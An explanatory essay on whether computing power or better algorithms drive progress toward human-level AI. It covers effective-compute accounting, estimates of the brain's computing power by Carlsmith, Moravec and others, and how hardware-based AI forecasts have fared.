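# Computing power or better algorithms: what drives progress toward human-level AI, and how hardware-based forecasts go wrong

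## What the hardware and algorithm explanations claim

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do about the full range of people's intellectual work. Forecasters have tried for decades to predict when it will arrive, and they disagree about what it depends on. The hardware explanation claims that it will arrive when computers are powerful enough, which usually means as powerful as a human brain. The algorithm explanation claims that it will arrive when someone finds the right algorithm, or procedure for carrying out a computation, and that faster computers are of little use to people who don't know what to compute.

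Whether progress depends mainly on hardware or algorithms affects how well anyone can predict when human-level AI will arrive. Computing has been getting cheaper for roughly as long as electronic computers have existed, so a forecaster can extend the price trend to the year when brain-like computing power becomes affordable. That year is a rough estimate for human-level AI if hardware is the main constraint, but it is of little use if progress depends on undiscovered algorithms, which have no price trend to extend.

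### Two possibilities and the ground between them

Writing for AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, Katja Grace (2015) asked in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* what happens when big projects can afford as much computation as a brain performs. One possibility is human-level AI "then and there". Perhaps the brain relies on easy algorithmic ideas, so that anyone with enough hardware and a moderate effort at brain-like software could build something about as good as a brain. The other possibility is that brain-scale hardware is "basically irrelevant". Perhaps evolution found deep algorithmic tricks that nobody has worked out, and replacing them with brute force would take an impossible amount of hardware.

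Grace placed most of the plausible cases between these two, with hardware and software both helping. In those cases, human-level AI is still more likely than usual around the hardware date. If that period passes without human-level AI, the strongest version of the hardware explanation is wrong.

Forecasts based on the hardware explanation usually follow the steps that Grace (2015) laid out in *How AI timelines are estimated*. The forecaster estimates how much computation the brain does, extrapolates the falling price of computing to find the year when that much computation becomes cheap, and adds a guess for how long the software will take after that. Grace objected that this treats a certain amount of hardware as a requirement, when people can often get the same performance from good software on modest hardware or from poor software on a lot of it. In her example, from the board game Go,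 the strong program MoGo with enough hardware for 64 simulations could match the weak program FatMan with enough for 1,024.

The same reasoning applies to the brain. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) defines human-level hardware as hardware that performs as many computations per second as a brain at no greater cost. Human-level software is software that uses its hardware as efficiently as the brain does. Together, the two are enough for human-level AI. But more efficient software could reach human level on less hardware, and less efficient software would need more, so the date when human-level hardware arrives does not by itself determine when human-level AI will.

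"Human-level" is an imprecise term. Grace (2015) pointed out in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* that skills develop at different rates, so a machine that acquires the last human skill will be far beyond people in many others. Computers, for example, passed people at arithmetic long ago. Some writers prefer "artificial general intelligence", which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define in *International AI Safety Report 2026* as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Forecasters use different thresholds, so two forecasts with the same date can be about different events.

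### Counting operations

Compute is computing power used for a task. *Transformative AI and Compute* notes that the word can mean either a total number of operations or a rate of operations per unit of time. The total is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The rate is measured in FLOP/s, the number of such operations per second. Older texts often write FLOPS for the rate, which makes the two easy to mix up.

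A hypothetical chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Ten thousand such chips, working at full speed for a hundred days, perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is a realistic total for a large AI project. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the largest projects to date probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less than that, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report of December 2026.

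Those totals are training compute. During training, a model, the program at the core of an AI system, learns from data by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers. Running compute is the number of operations per second needed to run the finished model. Suppose a model takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. A cluster of machines that completes the training in 10⁷ seconds, or about four months, works at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Once training ends, the same cluster can run ten thousand copies at once.

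Estimates of the brain's speed are in FLOP/s, so the natural comparison is with running compute. We can't directly infer from them how much training a machine would need before it could use that speed well. The comparison is also harder because many recent models give better answers with more compute at the time of use, as Bengio and colleagues describe. A single finished model can therefore perform at several levels, depending on how much compute its operator uses.

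In its plainest sense, a hardware overhang is a state in which enough computing power for some capability already exists and only the software is missing. The term has no agreed definition, and *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises writers to avoid it or define it every time. Forecasters worry about an overhang because, as AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* explains, plentiful hardware would let developers run many copies of the first powerful system almost immediately. If the software comes first, while hardware is still expensive, powerful systems stay rare for a time.

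A milder overhang came before the current wave of AI. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) cites this as one reason growth could be so quick afterwards, because developers could easily use the same kind of chip to train language models.

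### How the two inputs combine

Researchers usually compare hardware with methods by measuring the contribution of each in training compute. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI defines software progress as a reduction in the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data. For example, if one team needs 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model that passes a certain exam, and a year later another team needs only 2 × 10²³, efficiency has improved by a factor of five. OpenAI's GPT-5 is a real example, though without exact figures. Bengio and colleagues note that it probably took less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 but outperformed it on a range of tests.

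Many writers call all of this "algorithmic progress". Ho thinks this is probably a misnomer, since cleaner or better-chosen training data can reduce the compute needed without any change in the algorithm. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by listing data as a third input alongside compute and algorithms. If the only two inputs are hardware and software, data counts as software.

Effective compute puts the two together. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the amount of raw computation that would have given the same performance without any new algorithms. In a 2020 analysis of efficiency trends, OpenAI compared the idea to adjusting money for inflation: a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012, so the bare totals for the two years are not comparable. As a formula,

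E = A × C

where C is training compute, A is the efficiency gain accumulated since some baseline year, and E is effective compute. With a gain of five, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP is worth 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the baseline year's methods.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so growth in one increases the gain from growth in the other. To use invented numbers, if training compute grew fourfold each year and efficiency doubled, effective compute would grow eightfold each year.

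| Year | Training compute C | Efficiency gain A | Effective compute E | Doublings of C, A and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2, 1, 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 4 | 64 | 4, 2, 6 |
| 3 | 64 | 8 | 512 | 6, 3, 9 |

Subtraction doesn't give a stable measure of how much of this growth is due to compute, because the result depends on which gain is counted first. If compute is counted first in the first year, it raises effective compute from 1 to 4, a rise of 3. The efficiency gain then raises it from 4 to 8, a rise of 4, so efficiency looks slightly more important. If efficiency is counted first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 2, a rise of 1. Compute then raises it from 2 to 8, a rise of 6, so compute looks six times as important.

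Logarithms remove the problem, because they turn multiplication into addition:

log E = log A + log C

The last column of the table does this by counting doublings. Each year brings two doublings of compute and one of efficiency, three in all. Compute therefore contributes two thirds of the growth and efficiency one third, whichever is applied first. Logarithms in any base give the same result. In base 10, log 4 / log 8 is 0.602 / 0.903, or two thirds.

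The compute share reflects higher spending as well as better chips. For example, training compute could rise fourfold because chips do twice as much per dollar and a developer spends twice as many dollars. A forecaster who extrapolates only the price of hardware would miss the doubling that came from spending.

One of the formula's two weaknesses is that A may depend on C. A new method might halve the compute needed for small models and cut it tenfold for large ones. A team that scales up from small to large would then see its efficiency gain rise from two to ten without inventing anything, and the log method would attribute the improvement to software. Ho draws this as two lines, one for each method, on a graph of capability against training compute. A single value of A describes the gain at every scale only if the lines are parallel.

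Efficiency gains are also a weak measure of progress on entirely new capabilities, because they compare two ways of reaching the same result, and the old way may never have reached it. OpenAI cautioned that when a capability first appears, an algorithmic breakthrough may have reduced the computing required from a totally infeasible amount to a merely large one. This weakness matters because many supporters of the algorithm explanation think a method of this kind is what is missing.

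### Three questions that need separate answers

Asking whether "hardware or software drives AI" can mean several things. AI Impacts' *Research topic*, an agenda for studying this, distinguishes four questions: what drives progress now, how much a small improvement in either would raise performance, whether one can substitute for the other, and whether software progress itself depends on hardware. Arguments about when human-level AI will arrive tend to confuse three questions with one another.

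**Which input is scarce now?** The scarce input is the one that limits the next step of progress. The developer in the table owes two thirds of its past growth to compute, but if it can now easily double its chips and its researchers have run out of ideas for using them, good ideas are the scarce input. The scarce input can also change within a few years. Second Thoughts describes a move from an overhang to a "crunch", in which chips become hard to get.

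The log shares divide the credit for past growth between compute and efficiency, but they don't show what would have happened with less compute, because researchers also use compute to test new algorithms. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. As in the formula above, growth in compute and efficiency add up on a log scale, but they also assume that the pace of algorithmic improvement depends on the compute available for experiments. With the invented numbers, such a model still gives efficiency one third of the credit for past growth. Yet if all compute stopped growing, for experiments as well as for training, efficiency growth would eventually fade too. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is contestable, and a model in which researchers' labor matters more would give a different result.

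Past progress alone can't show which input sets the arrival date of human-level AI, because that also depends on what human-level AI requires. Suppose it requires 10,000 times today's effective compute. If effective compute grows eightfold a year, human-level AI arrives in about four and a half years. With growth in compute alone it takes between six and seven years, and with growth in efficiency alone about thirteen. But if human-level AI needs a method nobody has thought of, passing the 10,000-fold mark won't produce it, even with the same history and the same two-thirds share for compute.

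In the article on how timelines are estimated, Grace drew a curve through all the combinations of hardware and software that would produce human-level AI. If large improvements in software save only a little hardware, good and mediocre designs need roughly the same computing power, and the date when that power becomes available is a good forecast of when human-level AI will arrive. If small improvements in software save a lot of hardware, the arrival date depends on when someone thinks of them. Grace knew of no strong evidence for either possibility.

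The evidence on when human-level AI will arrive includes measurements of the brain, the record of forecasts that gave dates, and arguments from principle about whether hardware can make up for missing ideas. Controlled experiments and data on released models mainly concern past progress. Studies of research done with limited computing power test whether algorithms can advance on their own, and fiction shows what its writers assumed a thinking machine would need.

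## Measuring the brain's computing power

A brain-scale estimate is a guess at how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do what a human brain does. Nobody can measure this directly, because brain cells don't do arithmetic on decimal numbers. Researchers start from things they can measure, such as the number of connections between cells or the power the brain consumes, and convert them into operations per second. AI Impacts has collected estimates ranging from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s.

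Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, used four methods to estimate the answer. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, consulted more than 30 experts and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain at any cognitive task. He gave less than a 10% chance that matching it requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s. Both figures assume that the right software already exists and that the computer has enough memory and fast enough internal connections. He also warned that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

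An amount of computing power that is enough to match the brain may be more than is necessary. Carlsmith compares the problem to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by studying the only bridge in town. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might use far fewer.

### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike travels down a neuron's output fiber to junctions called synapses, where it raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron. When that neuron's voltage passes a threshold, it fires its own spike.

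Carlsmith relies most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the compute needed to model this signaling. A lot of chemistry goes on inside a neuron, but it affects what the brain does only by changing the signals that the neuron sends. A model that reproduces the signals can therefore leave out most of the chemistry. For the synapses, the calculation is:

FLOP/s = number of synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

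A typical neuron has between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, which gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain. Carlsmith uses an average firing rate of 0.1 to 1 spike per second. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some older estimates assume an average near that, but spikes use energy. Carlsmith cites a 2003 calculation by Peter Lennie that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

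The operations per spike are harder to estimate. In the simplest model, each synapse has a fixed strength, and a spike adds that strength to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. Real synapses are more complicated. For example, the effect of a spike rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one published model uses 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP as his high figure to allow for other complications.

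| Assumptions | Calculation | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's low end | 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes × 1 FLOP | 10¹³ |
| A case in the middle | 10¹⁴ synapses × 1 spike × 10 FLOP | 10¹⁵ |
| Carlsmith's high end | 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike × 100 FLOP | 10¹⁷ |
| Every synapse updated each millisecond | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 1,000 updates × 1 FLOP | 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ |
| A large neural network for every neuron | 10¹¹ neurons × 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 2 × 10²¹ |

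The number of operations per spike accounts for a factor of 100 in Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and the synapse count and firing rate account for a factor of ten each. The last two rows of the table show that the level of detail in the model can change the estimate by far more than any of these.

The formula includes no operations for a synapse between spikes. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. With an update every millisecond, a synapse that receives one spike per second needs a thousand updates per spike. Even at one FLOP per update, the low end of the resulting estimate equals the top of Carlsmith's range.

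The last row comes from a 2020 experiment in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer. They needed a network with seven layers, which by Carlsmith's calculation takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s for that one cell. When they removed the effects of one type of receptor from the neuron model, a much smaller network was enough, which suggests that the receptor makes the neuron's behavior much harder to predict.

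Carlsmith took the result as a sign of possible hidden complexity but didn't give it much weight. The researchers thought a smaller network could probably do the job, and theirs predicted spikes and voltages very precisely, perhaps more precisely than the brain's work requires. Predicting a system can also take more computation than the system could usefully perform. Carlsmith gives the example of a hurricane, which may take a supercomputer to predict.

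There is also an argument that modeling this kind of complexity should take little extra computation. The receptors sit on dendrites, the branching fibers that collect a neuron's inputs. Suppose a simple model neuron uses 1,000 FLOP to add up 1,000 inputs and 10 more to work out its response, for a total of 1,010. If it instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and uses 10 FLOP to transform the result, the branches use 1,100 FLOP and combining them takes another 20, for a total of 1,120. The neuron can now respond to its inputs in more complex ways with about 11% more computation. However, this assumes that the model already performs an operation for every input at every step. If it performs one only when a spike arrives, but still has to recompute each branch every millisecond, a hundred branches could raise the total a hundredfold.

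### Firing, learning and slower signals

A model must also compute when each neuron fires. The brain has far fewer neurons than synapses, but the model may need to update each neuron many times between spikes. A simplified neuron model by Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 FLOP per neuron per simulated millisecond, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents across a neuron's membrane, takes 120 FLOP per neuron per tenth of a millisecond, or about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was probably more detailed than necessary, so he used 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his upper figure for firing.

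Learning is one of the largest uncertainties, because nobody knows what rules the brain uses to change its synapses. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for it. One reason for not allowing more is that the usual way of training artificial networks takes only about twice as much computation per step as running the same network without learning. Some of the brain's learning processes are also slow, so a model might not need to update them often.

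The budget would be too small if learning depends on fast, complicated chemistry at every synapse. If each synapse had ten interacting chemical quantities that changed 100 times a second, and each change took one FLOP, learning would take 1,000 FLOP per second per synapse, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for 10¹⁴ synapses. This is the top of Carlsmith's range, and it covers only learning.

The brain also has slower ways of signaling. Some chemicals spread through the space between cells and affect whole groups of neurons. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, respond to neurons and can influence them. Carlsmith adds little to his estimate for these signals because most of them are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes. Glia are about as numerous as neurons, but they use far less energy.

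### Where counting parts goes wrong

Counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate its computing power. Carlsmith shows this with the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and arrive at 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip's actual speed is about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, lower by a factor of about 200,000.

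Counting synapses could be a similar mistake if groups of neurons work together as single units. Brain recordings give this some support, since activity in local networks of thousands of neurons seems to follow patterns that about ten variables can describe. Neurons are also noisy, so the brain may use many of them to represent one quantity reliably, where a computer would need only a single number.

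A model can just as easily leave out something important. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. A shortage of computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle, since simulating 302 neurons takes little of it under almost any of the models above. Researchers still don't know enough about what each neuron does. They also don't know this for the human brain, so it is hard to tell whether a model with 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has kept the right details.

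Overall, Carlsmith found the reasons to go below his range more convincing than the reasons to go above it.

### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method takes a piece of the brain whose job computers can already do, measures how much computation a computer needs for that job, and scales this up to the whole brain. This avoids having to count the brain's parts.

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million fibers carry its output to the brain, and each one reports edges or movement in a small patch of the image. The retina seems to process about ten images a second. From experience with robot vision, Moravec knew that a program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement. That gives:

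10⁶ detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second

The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This is only roughly comparable with the other estimates, because an instruction isn't the same as a floating-point operation.

Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's special chips did the work of a computer running about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or one thirtieth of the estimate for a brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody has measured that efficiency. If it were 1/3,000, the same reasoning would imply that the brain is a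 hundred times faster than estimated.

The retina also does more than detect edges and movement. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal that an expected flash did not appear, and adjust to different levels of light. Researchers have since trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain. Carlsmith estimated that these networks would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. He was unsure how much of that computation the retina's job requires.

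There is also no obvious way to scale up from the retina to the whole brain. The brain is between 10³ and 10⁶ times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, volume, energy use or synapses. Scaling up Moravec's figure for the retina by this range gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ instructions per second for the brain, while scaling up the neural-network estimates gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s. The retina may also be a poor sample, because it is more specialized than most of the brain and probably changes less through learning.

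Another version uses the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* (Carlsmith, 2020), a summary of the longer report, compares the visual cortex with EfficientNet-B2, a neural network that sorts photographs into categories. The network takes about 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, so the network would need about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match their pace.

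To extend this estimate to the whole brain, Carlsmith had to guess two more numbers. In his middle case, fully human-level recognition takes 100 times the computing power of the network, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and the task uses 1% of the visual cortex. The visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain. Scaling up gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other guesses gave results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He called his inputs "very made-up" and treated the result only as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

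Eric Drexler, a researcher on advanced technologies, made similar comparisons with AI systems for image recognition, speech recognition and translation. According to AI Impacts, he found that the brain's basic functional capacity is below 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. His comparisons have the same weakness, since they depend on how much of the brain each task uses and whether the machine does the same job.

### Limits from energy and communication

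Physics may limit how much computing the brain can do. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. An ideal computer with the same energy supply could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s if each FLOP erased one bit, or about 10²¹ if each erased eight.

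This isn't a strict limit on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain, because the brain's operations may be nothing like ordinary FLOP. In theory, a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing few bits, so an ordinary computer might need more FLOP/s to match it than the energy limit allows. Carlsmith thought this unlikely, partly because several experts were confident that matching the brain takes far fewer FLOP/s than the limit.

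The fourth method looks at how fast the brain moves information around. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a benchmark called traversed edges per second, which measures how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large random network. If each spike crossing a synapse counts as following one link, the brain's score is:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

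To convert this to FLOP/s, AI Impacts looked at eight supercomputers and found that they perform roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they can follow per second. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between about 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

AI Impacts describes its measure as a relatively independent complement to estimates based on computation. But when converted to FLOP/s, it is less independent than it looks, because the number of links followed is the same product of synapses and spikes that Carlsmith used. The result is higher than his mainly because the conversion uses hundreds of operations per spike, while he assumed 1 to 100. That higher ratio comes from the design of supercomputers, and AI Impacts hasn't investigated whether brains have a similar one.

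Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy on the project, reached a much lower answer with a different comparison. He roughly estimated that the brain's ability to move information is no better than a V100's. If its computing ability is no better either, 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. Carlsmith hadn't checked either estimate. They differ by a factor of at least about a hundred, so estimates based on communication don't yet narrow the range much.

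### Simulating a brain or matching what it does

The highest estimates come from people who asked what it would take to simulate a brain. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, a simulation detailed enough to behave like the original brain. AI Impacts reports their figures for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop found most plausible:

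- 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons
- 10²² FLOP/s for the electrical behavior of the cells, including the currents through their membranes
- 10²⁵ FLOP/s for the chemistry inside the cells as well

These figures don't contradict Drexler's estimate of less than 10¹⁵, because a machine can match what a brain does without simulating it. A laptop, for example, can multiply two numbers in a few steps, but getting the answer by simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator would take vastly more work. Moravec made the same distinction about his own figure. It works out at about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at a time.

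The two approaches also need different kinds of knowledge. Emulation needs a lot of hardware and a very detailed scan of a brain, but its builders could copy parts without understanding what they do. Matching the brain's abilities needs much less hardware, but only after someone has found programs that do the same work efficiently. The low estimates therefore depend on programs that, according to people who think better algorithms drive progress, are still missing.

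### Comparing the brain with current chips

When Carlsmith wrote, a V100 cost about $10,000 and ran at up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Fugaku, a supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The H100, a data-center chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has a specified peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 16-bit calculations. Nvidia has since released faster chips, but the H100's speed is a convenient unit because it is about the amount that Carlsmith thought was probably enough.

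| Estimate | Question | FLOP/s | H100 chips at peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, from the retina | Matching | 10¹⁴ (instructions) | about 0.1 |
| Drexler | Matching | below 10¹⁵ | less than 1 |
| Carlsmith, from neurons | Matching | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 0.01 to 100 |
| AI Impacts, from communication | Matching | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | 10 to 300 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | Simulating | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 |
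| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | Simulating | 10²² | 10 million |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | Simulating | 10²⁵ | 10 billion |

If the estimates of the computing speed needed to match the brain are right, that speed is already easy to buy. Even 10¹⁷ FLOP/s takes only about a hundred chips, and large AI developers own far more than that.

One argument puts the figure even lower, with 10¹⁴ FLOP/s as a conservative upper limit. It uses Carlsmith's formula but takes the lower synapse count of 10¹⁴, because many neurons have fewer synapses than the well-studied ones in the cortex. At 0.1 to 1 spike per second and one FLOP per spike, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. A program that captured the brain's methods directly, without imitating individual neurons, might need much less. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home gaming computers, runs at about 8 × 10¹³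 FLOP/s, so on this view a home computer could be fast enough to run human-level AI.

The main objection is that a graphics chip's peak speed is a poor guide to its performance on brain-like work. These chips are fastest at dense calculations, in which nearly every number in a large grid takes part. The brain's activity is sparse, since each neuron connects to only a tiny fraction of the others and most synapses are silent at any moment. A chip that treated the brain as a dense grid would spend most of its time multiplying by zero. If it needed a grid of 10¹⁵ possible connections to hold 10¹⁴ real ones, and updated the grid 100 times a second, it would perform 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, of which at most 10¹⁴ would be useful. Carlsmith regarded this waste as an engineering problem, and some newer chips are designed to avoid it.

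Memory could be a bigger problem than speed. Moravec assumed one byte of memory per synapse, which comes to 10¹⁴ bytes, or 100 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so storing that would take about 1,250 of them, even if one chip could do all the arithmetic. The chips would also have to fetch the data quickly enough. If every useful operation needs a new byte from memory, 10¹⁴ operations per second need 10¹⁴ bytes per second. An RTX 4090 can fetch about 10¹² bytes per second, so reaching that rate would take about a hundred cards.

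Defenders of the lower figure can reply that a program needn't store each of the brain's synapses separately. The brain may use many synapses to hold one piece of information, and what a person knows might fit into 10 to 100 gigabytes, which would remove most of the memory problem. But someone would have to work out how to store the knowledge that compactly, so this reply lowers the hardware requirement by requiring better software.

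All of these figures are for the compute needed to run a system, and training one can take far more. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. The ratio varies from system to system, so forecasters need a further assumption to estimate training compute, for example that a machine must perform as much computation to learn as a person's brain does while growing up. To forecast a date, they also have to assume that a known training method would work.

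## Forecasts based on the brain, and how they turned out

Several forecasters have combined an estimate of the brain's computing power with the trend in computing prices to predict a date for human-level AI. Some of those dates have passed, so we can check them. Each forecast contains two predictions: when hardware will reach a certain speed or price, and when human-level AI will follow. The hardware prediction can be right even if the AI prediction is wrong.

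### Moravec's hardware date

Hans Moravec made one of the earliest such forecasts. In 1988, the year he published *Mind Children*, he predicted that human-level AI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

In the 1998 essay with his retina estimate, Moravec gave a separate date for hardware. He estimated the brain's speed at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second) and expected home computers to reach it before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of that speed, and he thought their successors would pass it in about ten years. But he doubted that anyone would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can. He argued that machines with human-like performance would make economic sense when their "brains" cost about $1,000.

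According to Moravec, computers doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. A typical AI program in 1998 had about 500 MIPS, so it needed a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. That would take until about 2016 at one doubling a year, 2024 at one every 18 months, or 2033 at one every two years. Moravec's forecast of the 2020s fits the 18-month pace.

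Moravec's forecast for speed was about right. Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, the gaming card from the previous section, in 2022 at $1,599. The $1,000 in his forecast was equivalent to about $1,800 by then. The card runs at about 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, and by a conversion that AI Impacts has used, 100 million MIPS is about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. A graphics card is less flexible than the general-purpose computers he had in mind, but AI programs use this kind of chip.

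The RTX 4090 has only 24 gigabytes of memory, about 1/4,000 of the 100 terabytes that Moravec assumed for a brain. If hardware must match his figures for both memory and computing speed, cheap brain-scale hardware is still some way off.

### Thirty years at one MIPS

Moravec also had to explain why AI had achieved so little by the 1990s. Many experienced researchers thought fully intelligent machines were centuries away. He replied that their programs had run on almost the same amount of computing power for thirty years.

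In the late 1950s, the few AI laboratories had some of the largest computers, such as the IBM 704, which provided a good fraction of one MIPS. After that, the money available for each machine fell about as fast as computing got cheaper. In the 1970s researchers used PDP-10 computers with just under one MIPS. They bought Vax machines for $100,000 in the early 1980s and Sun workstations for $10,000 a few years later, both of which provided about one MIPS. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the computing power available to individual AI programs hardly increased.

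After 1990 the computing power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998. In the same years, programs began to read printed text, recognize continuous speech and steer vehicles across the country. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. It ran for five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken nearly five years on a one-MIPS machine.

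Computer vision followed a similar pattern. A program with one MIPS could track a white line, one with 10 MIPS could follow a complicated gray patch, and one with 100 MIPS could follow a road. Finding three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene seemed to need about 10,000 MIPS, because programs running at 10 MIPS could do it but took about an hour.

Chess provides a rough comparison group for Moravec's argument, because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines throughout the thirty years for the publicity. Chess programs improved steadily, from a rating of about 800 in 1956, a beginner's level, to over 2,700 in 1997. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, better stored knowledge and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences the machines could examine.

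This is good evidence that a shortage of computing power held AI back, but it doesn't show that hardware alone was enough, because methods were changing too. Moravec noted that the best one-MIPS programs were written by hand, while programs with 100 MIPS did better by learning their settings from examples. Faster computers made learning practical, but researchers still had to work out how a program should learn. Chess is also an unusually favorable case for hardware, since a program can improve just by searching more moves.

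### What brain-scale hardware cost in 2015

Moravec's 1988 forecast of human-level AI by 2010 was wrong. The hardware explanation could still be right if the necessary hardware wasn't yet affordable. Grace made it possible to check this in 2015 by calculating the hourly cost of hardware that matched each estimate of the brain's computing power.

She estimated that one FLOP/s cost about $10⁻¹³ per hour, and that prices fell tenfold roughly every four years. Hardware can compete with a worker paid $100 an hour once it costs $100 an hour or less. The table also includes Carlsmith's later estimate at the same price.

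| Brain-scale estimate | FLOP/s | Price per hour in 2015 | Year the price reaches $100 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, converted from MIPS | 3 × 10¹³ | $3 | about 2009 |
| Carlsmith, the amount probably enough | 10¹⁵ | $100 | 2015 |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | 2019 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | 2027 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10²² | $1 billion | 2043 |
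| Sandberg and Bostrom, cell chemistry | 10²⁵ | $1 trillion | 2055 |

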